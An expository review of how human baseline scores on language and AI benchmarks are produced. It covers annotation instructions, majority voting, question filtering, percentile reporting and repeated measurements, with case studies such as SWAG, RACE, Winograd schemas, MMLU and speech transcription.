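Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, randomly divided 60 Mechanical Turk workers in the UK into three groups of 20. Every group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, but with different instructions:

- **Personal view:** workers said whether they personally felt that the post was hateful, ignoring what other people might think.
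- **Short definition:** workers said whether the post met "the criteria for hate speech", which a single sentence defined as abuse aimed at a protected group or its members.
- **Detailed guidelines:** workers answered the same question about criteria, with a link to a full set of guidelines.

| Instructions | Agreement between pairs of workers | Kappa | Highest possible single-rater score on any answer key |
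|---|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 | About 86% |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | About 85% |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | About 97% |

People given the short definition agreed with each other no more than people asked for their personal view. The two groups also did not differ systematically in which posts their members disagreed about, and Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little guidance fall back on their own opinions.

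The last column is calculated from the agreement figures. Suppose a share *s* of a group gives the more popular answer to a post. Two members picked at random then agree with a probability of about *s*² + (1 − *s*)². The group's average score on that post is at most *s*, and it reaches *s* only if the answer key matches the majority answer. The workers with the short definition agreed so little that they could average no more than about 85%, even if the key matched their majority answer on every post. Vague instructions can therefore keep single-rater scores well below 100%, however hard people try. A majority vote isn't subject to this limit, but it is still wrong on items that most workers misread in the same way.

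High agreement does not make labels accurate, however. Röttger and colleagues chose 100 posts that an older dataset labels hateful and 100 that it labels not hateful. In the group with detailed guidelines, the less common label made up only about 17% of the answers, as calculated from the group's kappa and percentage agreement. Since the older labels are split evenly, those workers could match them at most about 67% of the time on average, even though they agreed with one another 94% of the time.

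The workers were not necessarily wrong. Only two of three annotators had backed each of the older labels, because Röttger and colleagues picked posts that had caused disagreement. Detailed guidelines get everyone to apply one rule, and people who prefer another rule may reject the result. A social media company needs this consistency from its moderators, but it would hide the differences that a researcher studying public opinion wants to measure. Röttger and colleagues call the first approach, applying one rule, "prescriptive" and the second, recording people's own views, "descriptive". A benchmark with one correct answer per item is prescriptive, even if its makers never wrote the rule down.

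The experiment probably exaggerates how much guidelines matter on ordinary items. Röttger and colleagues chose divisive posts, and they put equal numbers of men and women in each group because they expected this to increase disagreement. They also note that people can agree closely on clear cases with minimal guidelines. The guidelines may not explain the whole difference, because the prompt that linked to them also told workers to disregard their personal feelings, while the prompt with the short definition did not.

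Other features of a task can also affect how people label. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), researchers randomly assigned annotators to five versions of a task on hate speech and offensive language. The share of posts that annotators labeled hateful or offensive differed considerably between versions, as did the predictions of BERT models trained on the labels.

*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), a study of language models as annotators, notes that repeating a task under one design shows whether the labels are repeatable, but not whether they would change under another reasonable design. The same applies to human baselines. Hiring more workers makes the score more precise, but doesn't show how the same workers would have done with other instructions.

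### Marking the words that support an answer

Some researchers try to explain a language model's answer by identifying the words in the text that led to it. To judge an explanation method, they compare the words it picks with the words that people mark as important, which are treated as correct. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) noticed that several datasets of human markings did not report who the workers were or exactly what they had been asked to do, and ran experiments that varied both.

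One experiment used 100 movie reviews from SST-2, one of the GLUE tasks, and 100 multiple-choice questions from CoS-E, a dataset about common sense. Three workers saw each text with its correct answer and marked the words that supported that answer.

Chiang and Lee first compared workers with approval rates above 80%, 90% and 95%. On CoS-E, about 17% of submissions at the 80% threshold had no words marked, compared with about 1.7% at the 95% threshold, although the instructions warned that such work would be rejected. But some workers in every group marked words apparently at random, as did some with "Master" status, which Mechanical Turk gives to workers with a strong record. This fits Kummerfeld's finding that a high approval rate does not guarantee good work.

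For the experiment on instructions, Chiang and Lee therefore picked reliable workers by hand after a trial of ten similar tasks. They tested seven sets of instructions:

| Instructions | Share of words marked in SST-2 | Share of words marked in CoS-E |
|---|---|---|
| Four vague wordings, such as words that "support" the answer | 29–38% | 30–43% |
| A vague wording with four examples of short markings | 36% | 33% |
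| The same wording with four examples of long markings | 45% | 38% |
| Mark a word if removing it would make you less confident in the answer | 21% | 20% |

On the movie reviews, workers agreed most when they had the removal rule. Examples changed how much they marked but did not make them agree more. The examples of short markings did not shorten the markings, since workers with the same wording and no examples marked only 32% of the words. This is relevant to QQP, where the GLUE workers had labeled examples but no precise statement of the rule.

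Most of the findings about agreement did not hold on CoS-E. Chiang and Lee suggest that its shorter texts and less subjective questions led people to similar answers anyway. A precise rule may help most when people would otherwise interpret a task differently.

The instructions also affected which explanation method looked best. On the movie reviews, the integrated gradients method agreed with people most closely under the removal rule, scoring 0.47 against 0.42 for the next two methods. With the examples of long markings, it scored 0.34 and the other two scored 0.41. These differences come from only 100 texts, and Chiang and Lee give no margins of error. Still, the result illustrates how the instructions used to collect gold labels can favor one system over another.

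### Examples that question writers copy

Instructions can shape a benchmark even earlier, when workers write its questions. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 language benchmarks whose makers had shown workers an average of 8.4 example questions. The researchers identified the most common pattern of words in each set of examples and counted how often it appeared in the finished benchmark. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the examples and about 60% of the questions workers wrote.

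MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time, is an extreme case. All three examples for its duration questions began with "how long", and 87.6% of the resulting test questions followed the same pattern.

The overlap alone does not prove that workers copied the examples, because many of the patterns are ordinary ways to begin an English question, such as "What is". In MultiRC, questions beginning this way made up 14% of the examples but 42% of the test set, so workers may have written many of them without prompting from the examples.

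Parmar and colleagues tested the explanation by asking ten graduate students in language processing to write questions for two of the benchmarks, using instructions with or without the examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the duration questions when the students saw examples and 38% when they did not. For Quoref, a test of working out who or what a text refers to, "What is the name" appeared in 32% and 8% of questions, respectively. Ten people are too few to measure the effect precisely, but both differences are large.

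Workers who write benchmark questions usually supply the answers too, so the examples they are shown influence the answer key. A test made up mostly of "how long" questions has mostly durations as its gold labels. This narrows what the benchmark measures, though it does not make the labels wrong.

Repetitive questions may also help systems more than people. Parmar and colleagues trained models on seven of the benchmarks, and the smaller models averaged an F1 of 56.4 on test questions that followed the pattern and 52.4 on the rest. For larger models, the gap was only 1.4 points. Parmar and colleagues did not test whether the pattern helps people, but a person presumably finds "How long did it take?" no easier than "What was its duration?" If so, the examples would raise the systems' scores relative to the human baseline without making human answers worse.

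### Training the writers with feedback

A randomized trial by Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, tested whether training helps workers write harder questions. Each worker read short passages and wrote two multiple-choice questions about each one. The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of four procedures:

- **Basic:** workers received instructions with examples of good and bad questions.
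- **Explanation:** workers also explained the reasoning that each question required.
- **Expert feedback:** workers took a tutorial and then completed three practice rounds, with experts grading their questions and sending comments.
- **Crowd feedback:** the procedure was nearly the same, but other workers took over most of the grading.

In both feedback groups, the researchers kept only the better workers after each stage. Of the 150 who finished the tutorial, 20% reached the final round. Workers in the expert group who reached that round had spent an estimated six to seven hours in training and earned about $120 each.

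A separate pool of workers then answered questions from all four groups, mixed together. To qualify, they had to get at least three of five trial questions right. Ten workers answered each question in a sample of about 500 per group. Four of these answers and the writer's own determined the gold label, and a vote among the other six gave the human score. The table compares this score with the accuracy of two language models.

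| How the writers worked | Human vote | RoBERTa | UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 95.9 | 87.2 | 92.5 |
| Explanation | 95.5 | 86.7 | 90.9 |
| Crowd feedback | 94.8 | 83.5 | 90.5 |
| Expert feedback | 92.8 | 80.6 | 89.8 |

Expert feedback to the question writers lowered everyone's score. The score of the human vote fell by 3.1 points, slightly more than sampling error would usually produce. The people answering had the same preparation throughout, so the drop must come from the questions. When two benchmarks have different human baselines, the lower one may therefore be lower because its question writers were better trained, rather than because the people answering were less prepared.

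RoBERTa's score fell more than the human score on the expert group's questions, but the score of the stronger model, UnifiedQA, did not. UnifiedQA trailed the human vote by 3.3 points on the basic questions and by 3.0 on the expert group's. Nangia and colleagues attributed some of the human errors to ambiguity and looked separately at questions on which the answerers were unanimous. On those, UnifiedQA trailed by 2.9 points for the basic questions and 6.7 for the expert group's. Selecting questions by human agreement favors people, as it did in the GLUE study. It also removed a larger share of the expert group's questions, because the answerers were unanimous on only 58% of them, compared with 71% of the basic ones.

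The trial can't separate the effects of learning and selection, since most trainees never reached the final round. Practice alone was apparently not enough, because the version with crowd feedback followed almost the same steps but produced easier questions. The crowd's grades were also less consistent, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.33, compared with 0.65 for the experts. Asking for explanations did little, and about half of a sample of 100 explanations were copies or near-copies of others.

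All of this evidence concerns people who write questions. It suggests that workers can learn a demanding standard from several hours of expert comments, but it doesn't show how many points similar training would add for people who answer questions. The practice rounds for GLUE and SuperGLUE did train answerers, but they also screened out weaker workers, so they don't show how much training alone adds either.

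### People with more guidance than the models

Systems usually learn from far more labeled examples than people see, but sometimes people get more guidance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a case involving nested sentences, in which one clause sits inside another. In "The keys that the guard near the doors carries are heavy", for example, a reader has to match "keys" with "are" and "guard" with "carries", despite the nouns in between.

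Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) found in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* that people did better than language models on difficult nested sentences. Lampinen noticed that the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received nothing to explain the task. He gave language models a prompt with a few examples, intended to match people's preparation. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the models then did as well as people or better, and also handled sentences nested more deeply than any that people had been tested on.

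The human lead in the original comparison thus depended at least partly on unequal preparation, so comparisons do not always put people at a disadvantage. Even though this one favored people, their score could underestimate their ability, because they might have done better with more training.

The form of a question can also hide a model's abilities. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) argues that a test often requires skills other than the one it is supposed to measure. As Millière and Rathkopf explain, researchers can ask a model which of two sentences is better English, or check which one it assigns a higher probability. The second method often gives better results because the model does not have to interpret a question about grammar. Hu and Frank expected such extra demands to hurt weaker models more, much as they hurt younger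 children more than older ones.

The GLUE workers may have faced a similar demand in CoLA's question about native speakers. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) traces the general point to a 2020 paper by Firestone, who distinguished performance (how well someone does on a particular test) from the competence behind it. Human baselines and model scores both measure performance.

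### Giving people and models the same prompt

One remedy, recommended by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, is to give people and AI systems the same instructions, examples (if any), answer format and tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* tells researchers to disclose mismatches between the human and AI tests, such as grading people only on questions in their own field.

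*GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) came close to this standard. Its benchmark presents 1,200 business dilemmas in Japanese, such as whether to replace a product that a disappointed customer accidentally broke when company policy forbids replacements. The respondent can follow the rule, make an exception or refer the decision to a superior. Seven crowd workers judged each dilemma using the same prompt as the models. The workers chose an answer with a button, whereas the models wrote a decision and a reason.

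The workers agreed very little, scoring 0.11 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Kawarada and colleagues took this as evidence that the dilemmas had no single correct answer, and compared how often people and models chose each option instead of calculating accuracy. For example, when breaking the rule would benefit the employee personally, people made exceptions 20.1% of the time, up from 10.9% without such pressure, while the leading models almost never did.

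Their interpretation is reasonable, but the prompt may have contributed to the disagreement. Respondents were told to consider the information carefully, but not how much weight to give the rule. The workers who labeled hate speech using a short definition agreed about as little, and detailed guidelines increased agreement. Giving both sides identical instructions makes the comparison fairer, but those instructions can still leave it unclear what the researchers want.

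In *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice*, Brglez and Vintar (2025) gave volunteers no instructions beyond the questions in SloPragEval, a Slovene test of implied meaning. They reasoned that each question already asked what the speaker meant. The models also saw only the questions. The 57 volunteers who finished their 50 questions averaged 84%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 81%.

One item shows how clearer instructions might have helped. Ema has spent her vacation in a forest cabin, and when a friend asks how it was, she replies, "It was so green." One answer option says the vacation did not impress her, and another says she is disappointed that she went to a nature park instead of the sea. Both are plausible if Ema was disappointed, but the second adds a reason she never gave. Telling readers how far to infer beyond the text would help them choose. Volunteers scored only about 67% on questions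 where the speaker was obscure or roundabout, and the results do not show whether clearer instructions would have raised that figure.

The 84% is also a single-rater score. Each question had at least six human answers, and scoring the majority vote would probably have put people further ahead of GPT-5, but Brglez and Vintar did not do this.

Asking the models the question in English instead of Slovene raised GPT-5's score by one point and that of a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek by eight. It lowered the score of GaMS, a model trained specially for Slovene, by eight points. The same slight change in wording can evidently help one system and hurt another, so identical prompts are not necessarily equally clear to everyone who receives them.

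Giving people and models the same instructions does not show what people could achieve with preparation. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems design research experiments, tried to set a strong human baseline. It paid 24 experienced researchers to spend 4 to 16 hours each studying the relevant field and writing a short review of it before starting the tasks. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

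## When the same task is given to other people or under better conditions

Several well-known language tasks have more than one human score, and the gap between scores on the same task ranges from less than one point to more than 50. In some cases researchers combined the same answers differently, and in others they tested people who knew far more about the subject.

### SWAG: one worker, five workers and an author

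*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) tests whether readers can tell what is likely to happen next in a video. They see a caption, such as one about a woman sitting down at a piano on stage, and pick one of four continuations. The right one in this example has her nervously setting her fingers on the keys. Five Mechanical Turk workers and one "expert", the paper's first author, answered 100 of the questions.

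| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One worker | 82.8% |
| Vote of three workers | About 85% |
| Vote of five workers | 88.0% |
| The first author | 85.0% |

The rise from 82.8% to 88.0% comes from voting, since the questions and the pool of workers stayed the same. If five workers with 82.8% accuracy made their mistakes independently, voting would raise their accuracy to about 96%, so these workers must often have chosen the same wrong ending.

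Some of the wrong endings are plausible. In a separate check, Zellers and colleagues took 100 questions that the best system had missed and asked workers to choose between the right ending and the one the system had picked. When the workers explained their choices, 12% of the reasons they gave were that both endings seemed equally likely. They still picked the right ending 94% of the time, but this figure is not comparable with the 88.0%, because a guess between two endings is right half the time.

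Comparing the expert's score with the workers' vote could hide a benefit of expertise, because it sets one person against five. The expert scored 2.2 points higher than a single worker, but with 100 questions the margin of error is about seven points either way. Zellers and colleagues inferred from the workers' vote that the upper limit for the dataset was probably above 88%. That is plausible, but the score of one expert, an author of the paper, is weak evidence of what experts could do. Nangia and Bowman later wrote that BERT outperformed "individual expert human annotators" on SWAG, although the SWAG paper tested only one.

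### RACE: a ceiling that nobody scored

Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *RACE*, collected nearly 100,000 multiple-choice questions from English exams for Chinese students aged 12 to 18. They reported 73.3% for crowd workers and 94.5% for "ceiling" human performance. The ceiling is the share of hand-checked questions that they judged valid, meaning unambiguous and with a correct answer. Nobody scored 94.5% on the test. A reader would get that score by answering every valid question correctly and every other question incorrectly. With four options per question, a reader who guessed on the invalid ones could reach about 96%.

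The choice of figure changes how far behind the systems appear to be. The best system in the paper scored 44.1%, which is 50 points below the ceiling but only 29 below the workers. The abstract reports the 50-point gap.

Two workers answered each of 500 questions, half from middle school exams and half from high school exams. All the workers had Mechanical Turk's "Master" status. They scored 85.1% on the middle school questions and 69.4% on the high school ones. The overall figure counts the high school questions about three times as heavily, roughly in line with their share of the dataset. A plain average would be 77%.

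Lai and colleagues explained the gap between the workers' scores and the ceiling by saying they could not guarantee that every worker was careful, especially with long, difficult passages. One of their sample passages shows how a hasty reader could get a question wrong. A girl named Alice hands a letter back to the mailman, saying that she can't afford the postage. A reader who stops there will answer that she had no money. Alice later explains that she had already learned the news from signs on the envelope, and the answer marked correct is that she knew what the letter contained.

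However, inattention would have to be very common to explain the whole gap. If workers performed at the ceiling when they paid attention and guessed at random otherwise, they must have guessed on about 15% of the middle school questions and 36% of the high school ones. They earned $1.00 for a high school passage with five questions, which is $10 an hour if it took six minutes. They also had to classify the kind of reasoning each question required, which may have distracted them or made them read more closely. They did worst on questions that required reasoning, which could be because they read hastily or because those questions are hard even for people who try.

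The ceiling may be too high. *STARC* (Berzak and Malmaud, 2020) reports that people unanimously judged 18% of RACE questions to have no unique correct answer, more than three times the share that Lai and colleagues rejected. If 18% is right, a perfect reader would score 82% by losing all of those questions, or about 91% by choosing at random between two good answers on each. The workers would then be 9 to 18 points below a perfect reader, not 21. RACE gives some reason to think that more careful people would score above 73.3%, but nobody gave the same 500 questions to a better-prepared group to measure the difference.

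### Winograd schemas: 92%, 96% and 100%

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" is the trophy, but if "large" is replaced with "small," "it" is the suitcase. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts that Hector Levesque proposed such sentences as a test of machine understanding, and that he and his collaborators expected people to score close to 100%.

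In 2015, David Bender tested 403 Mechanical Turk workers on Winograd schemas, and they averaged 92.1%. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz describe his study in *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (2016). They also ran their own test with 21 people, mostly computer science students at New York University. Later human scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE are higher, but the studies differ in almost every respect.

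| Study | People | Items | What they decided | Answers scored | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bender | 403 crowd workers | Public schemas, 40 questions per worker | Which noun the pronoun refers to | Individually | 92.1% |
| Davis and colleagues, schemas | 18 of the 21 people | 178 new sentences, 89 per person | Which noun, or "ambiguous" | Individually | 92% and 93% on two halves |
| Davis and colleagues, literary passages | 19 of the 21 people | 108 pronouns | Which noun, or "ambiguous" | Individually | 90.9% |
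| Nangia and Bowman (GLUE) | Crowd workers | 145 unpublished items | Whether a second sentence follows | Vote of five | 95.9% |
| Wang and colleagues (SuperGLUE) | Crowd workers | 146 unpublished items | Whether the pronoun refers to a given noun | Vote of five | 100% |

Voting alone could explain the difference between Bender's score and the GLUE score. Davis and colleagues published the number of people who answered each item correctly, so their results can be recounted as votes. At least 12 of the 19 participants got each literary item right, so a majority vote would have scored 100%, although they averaged 90.9% individually. On the schemas, most of the nine people who saw each sentence were right on 175 of the 178 sentences, so their vote would have scored 98%. Votes by five people drawn at random from those who answered each item would average about 98% on both kinds of item. The individual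 and voting scores use the same answers, so extra training or pay can't explain the improvement.

GLUE and SuperGLUE both used a vote of five people, so voting does not explain why humans scored 95.9% on GLUE's version of the test and 100% on SuperGLUE's. The items don't explain it either. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) treats the two tests as the same dataset, with test items from the same unreleased collection. The scores differ by six items. If each of the six errors had been equally likely to occur in either study, all six would occur in the same study only about 3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

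One possible cause is the format. The GLUE version gives a separate sentence with the pronoun replaced by a possible referent, such as "The demonstrators feared violence", and asks whether it follows from the original. A strict reader might say that even the natural reading does not follow. The SuperGLUE version marks a pronoun and a noun and asks whether the pronoun refers to the noun.

The GLUE results give some support to this explanation. When all five workers agreed, their answer matched the key 97.5% of the time, which means that all five disagreed with the key on up to three items. As with QQP, carelessness probably didn't cause these unanimous errors, and in SuperGLUE the workers' vote never contradicted the key. Unless someone corrected the key in the meantime, the GLUE workers probably shared an interpretation that the SuperGLUE question prevented. But the SuperGLUE workers were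 also paid more on average, had up to ten more practice items and took a stricter qualification test, and it isn't possible to tell from the published scores how much each difference mattered.

Davis and colleagues' participants worked on paper, in person, with about an hour to spend, and could ask what unfamiliar words meant. They averaged 92% to 93% on the schemas, almost the same as Bender's crowd workers, who took about 15 seconds a question. Two thirds of the participants were not native English speakers, which may have offset the better conditions. On the literary passages, native speakers averaged 95% and the others 88%, but leaving out the three lowest-scoring participants removed nearly all of the difference. The two studies also used different sentences. Still, if inattention had greatly lowered the crowd workers' scores, the gap between the two groups would probably have been larger.

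Changing the items had a bigger effect. For a competition in 2016, Davis and colleagues selected 60 of the literary items, mainly ones that people had agreed on. The same people's existing answers were 96.75% correct on these 60, nearly six points higher than on all 108. Davis and colleagues noted that this figure was not a sound statistical measure, and they suggested 90% as a conservative bar for "near human" performance.

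Kocijan and colleagues report that a system scored 90.1% on 273 of the public sentences in November 2019. This passed the 90% threshold but was two points below Bender's average, about five points below the 95% they give as the human success rate, and well below the score that any group described here reached by voting.

### MMLU: not knowing the answer

The largest gap between two human accuracy figures is on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, including law, medicine and abstract algebra. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) reported a score of 34.5% for Mechanical Turk workers without special training and estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%.

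Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy on MMLU without giving the test to a group of experts. Many of the questions come from real exams, so they used the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile where they could find it, and made an educated guess where they could not. For the US medical licensing questions, that score was about 87%. The estimate therefore describes a team of strong candidates, each answering only the questions in their own field. A single doctor would probably do badly on the law questions.

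Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. For inattention to explain the gap, people capable of scoring 89.8% would have had to guess on about 85% of the questions. It is much more likely that most workers did not know the answers. Someone who knows 13% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 34.5%, however hard they try.

This makes MMLU unlike RACE, where the passage contains most of what the reader needs. A worker offered a bonus might finish reading a passage, but would still lack the medical knowledge that some MMLU questions require. Some MMLU workers may have been careless too, and a more motivated group might have scored a few points higher. But 34.5% could still be a fair measure of what untrained people know, even though specialists know far more.

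### Transcribing telephone conversations

Researchers test speech recognition on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations between strangers. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript divided by the number of words in the reference transcript.

In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft measured a human error rate of 5.9%. They used the company's ordinary professional transcription process, in which one person transcribes the audio and a second listens again and corrects the text. Their system's error rate was 5.8%, and they announced that it had reached human parity.

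Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM repeated the human measurement in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). Three transcribers worked independently and a fourth person checked their work. The best of the three had an error rate of 5.1%. IBM's system had an error rate of 5.5%, which was better than Microsoft's human figure but worse than IBM's. Later in 2017, Microsoft reported a system that matched IBM's human figure of 5.1%.

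The human error rate fell much further on CallHome, a set of calls mostly between friends and relatives, from 11.3% for Microsoft's transcribers to 6.8% for IBM's. Microsoft's system had an error rate of 11.0% there, slightly below the first figure but far above the second.

Both studies used professional transcribers, so the improvement can't come from replacing amateurs with experts. More careful work probably explains much of it, particularly on CallHome. But IBM reported the best of three transcribers, chosen after all three were scored, which gives a lower error rate than a typical transcriber would achieve. Using different people may also have helped. The two studies measured professionals under different procedures, and Microsoft's claim of parity held only under its own.

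### Translation, one sentence or one document at a time

A text has no single correct translation, so researchers often ask people to judge a human translation and a machine translation of the same text. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft had bilingual crowd workers rate translated sentences one at a time. The ratings showed no significant difference in quality between the Microsoft system's output and professional translations, and the researchers concluded that the system had reached parity.

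Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) tested this conclusion in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* by asking professional translators to compare the two versions, sometimes as isolated sentences and sometimes as whole documents. When judging how well isolated sentences conveyed the meaning of the Chinese, the translators preferred the machine's version 50% of the time and the human version 41% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. The difference was not statistically significant. With whole documents, they preferred the human version by 52% to 37%. They favored the human version in both conditions when judging how natural the English sounded.

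The human translations were the same, but the judges could now see errors that don't show in a single sentence, such as a system translating the same name in two different ways in one article. Because professionals judged both sentences and documents, the added context probably caused the change in their preference. Expertise may have mattered too, especially in judging how natural the English was, but the experiment did not have crowd workers make the same comparisons.

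### Why second scores tend to be higher

Few of these comparisons change only one thing. The SWAG vote and the recount of Davis and colleagues' answers isolate the effect of combining answers, and the translation experiment nearly isolates the effect of context. Between GLUE and SuperGLUE, the format, pay, practice and selection of workers all changed. The comparison of crowd workers with linguistics students on CoLA also changes more than one thing.

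The choice of which tasks to measure again can also make human scores seem to understate people's ability more than they do. Suppose workers would average 90% in the long run on each of many benchmarks, and researchers test them on 100 random items per benchmark. About one benchmark in five will report a human score of 87% or lower by chance. If researchers repeat only those measurements, with new items and no other change, the scores will rise by at least three points on average.

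Researchers have more reason to repeat a measurement when the first score looks low or a system has just passed it. IBM's study came a few months after Microsoft claimed parity. If IBM's transcribers had made as many errors as Microsoft's, the result would have been less interesting, and other teams that got similar results may not have published them. The published exceptions include Davis and colleagues' average, which was close to Bender's, and Berzak and Malmaud's result, which implies a lower ceiling for RACE.

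A better test would choose benchmarks without regard to their first human scores and randomly assign people from the same pool to different conditions. One group could follow the original procedure while another got more practice or better pay, with both answering the same items. Scoring each group's answers both individually and by vote would show how much of any gain came from people's own work and how much came from voting.

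## Ways a human score can come out too high

Some common procedures raise human scores. Researchers may drop the questions that people got wrong, report the best of several attempts or admit only the better workers. In recent years, some workers have also been submitting answers written by a language model. Careless workers, vague instructions and wrong labels can all lower a score, and researchers who measured the same task again usually got a higher one. But a baseline from a crowd with little training can still be too high.

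### Keeping the questions that people got right

Humanity's First Exam, a test by Kelly and colleagues, consists of questions that most people should find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Four people answered each of the 315 candidate questions, working alone with pen and paper. The researchers then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, and others that failed a later quality check. The human score was 80.3% on all 315 questions and 90.8% on the 136 that remained.

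The filter makes sense, since a test of easy questions should not include ones that many people get wrong. But it also guarantees a human score of at least 75%, because it removes every question that more than one person answered incorrectly.

Suppose all the questions were equally hard, and each of the four people had an 80% chance of answering any one correctly. By luck alone, all four would solve 41% of the questions, and exactly three would solve another 41%. The filter would keep both groups, and the human score on them would be 87.5%. New people would still score 80% on those questions, because they would be no easier than the ones the filter removed.

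Real questions differ in difficulty, so part of the rise in Humanity's First Exam is genuine, and the published counts let us estimate how much. All four people solved 159 of the 315 questions, and exactly three solved another 92. For the estimate, we can set one person aside, filter the questions by the other three people's answers, and score only the person set aside. The table shows the average after doing this for each of the four.

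| Rule for keeping a question | Score of the people whose answers decided | Score of someone whose answers did not |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of three solved it | About 89% | 83–85% |
| At least three of four solved it (the actual rule) | 90.8% | About 85% (estimated) |
| All three solved it | 100% | 87% |

The actual rule falls between the other two in strictness, so new people would probably have scored about 85%. Slightly less than half of the 10.5-point rise therefore comes from keeping easier questions, and the rest comes from using the same answers twice.

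Removing faulty questions does not explain the rise. People already averaged 90.8% on the 251 questions that passed the filter, and the quality check that followed did not change the score. A reviewer also attributed 244 of the 248 wrong answers to people's own mistakes.

Researchers can avoid this bias by testing people who played no part in choosing the final questions. ReCoRD, for example, used two workers to filter its questions and scored a third. By contrast, the 96.75% on the 60 pronoun questions for the 2016 Winograd competition came from the same people whose answers had guided the choice of questions. Testing new people gives a fair score for the questions that remain, though those questions are still easier than the original pool.

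Kelly and colleagues also kept only candidate questions that at least one of five AI models had failed. A test built from questions that people get right and models get wrong will favor people over those models. Most of the 18 models in the final ranking came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions, which probably weakens this effect.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of the prompts correctly, which is above all of these human figures. For a weaker model, the choice of human figure matters. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85.7%, five points below the published human score but about level with the estimate for new people. Kelly and colleagues were careful when they compared people with models. They used the human answers to all 315 questions and compared only which categories were hardest for each group.

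### Reporting the better attempts

A researcher can also raise the human score without removing anything, by reporting a statistic other than the average. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* for AutumnBench, a set of 129 problems about small grid worlds with unknown rules. AutumnBench is not a language benchmark, but the language models they tested read the grids as text. Participants first explore a world freely, then have to fill in a hidden part of a scene, reach a target arrangement or notice when a rule has changed.

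The researchers recruited 517 people through Prolific, an online platform. Each person solved five problems, which gave 20 attempts per problem. The "human" score on a problem is the 80th percentile of those attempts, so about four fifths of the attempts scored no higher.

Two of the three kinds of problem are graded pass or fail. On these, the 80th percentile is a pass if about five of the 20 people passed, so the "human" score can be full marks even when 15 people failed.

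The table shows how much this can change a score if everyone has the same chance of passing each problem. For comparison, it includes the best of three attempts, another statistic researchers sometimes report.

| Chance that one person passes | Best of three attempts | 80th percentile of 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 17% (guessing among six options) | 42% | 23% |
| 30% | 66% | 76% |
| 40% | 78% | 95% |
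| 50% | 88% | 99% |

People who fail more often than they pass can thus appear as a "human" who scores 95%.

Warrier and colleagues chose the 80th percentile because scores varied widely even after removing people who failed attention and comprehension checks. They thought the variation often reflected effort rather than ability, and they wanted to represent "the average engaged human". Their concern is reasonable, since the experiments on pay found that some people do worse when they have little reason to try, and an average includes everyone who clicked through without trying.

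But the 80th percentile overcorrects. Suppose 30% of the attempts come from people who make no effort and always fail, while the others pass 60% of the time. The average is 42%, which is 18 points below the pass rate of the engaged people, while the 80th percentile is above 96%, more than 36 points over it. Taking the 80th percentile on each problem removes low scores from people who tried as well as from those who didn't, and the people near the top change from problem to problem. It would be safer to define engagement before looking at the scores and then average everyone who meets the definition. Researchers could also use some problems to choose people and others to score them.

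The AI models had only one run per problem, so they did not benefit from such selection. People outscored all five models in every environment. The average participant may have done so too, but a comparison based on the 80th percentile cannot show this. The test also disadvantaged people in one way, because their screens advanced several frames a second whether or not they acted, while the models had unlimited time.

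The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for a brief justification when the human statistic is neither the average nor the measure used for the model. The AutumnBench paper gives one, but readers would also need the average to judge how much the choice of statistic mattered.

*SNEAK* (2026), a test of whether a writer can send a useful message without leaking information, reports the best of three human messages for each of 117 items. By that measure, people passed 54.7% of the items. If the best message was a passing one whenever any of the three passed, the pass rate for individual messages could be anywhere from 18% (one passing message per passed item) to 54.7% (all three). The paper fairly describes its figure as approximating an upper bound, so the figure is misleading only if quoted as what people typically score.

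### When a high baseline is the cautious choice

Researchers who claim that people still beat AI need to avoid inflating the human score, but a claim that AI beats people is stronger if the human score is generous.

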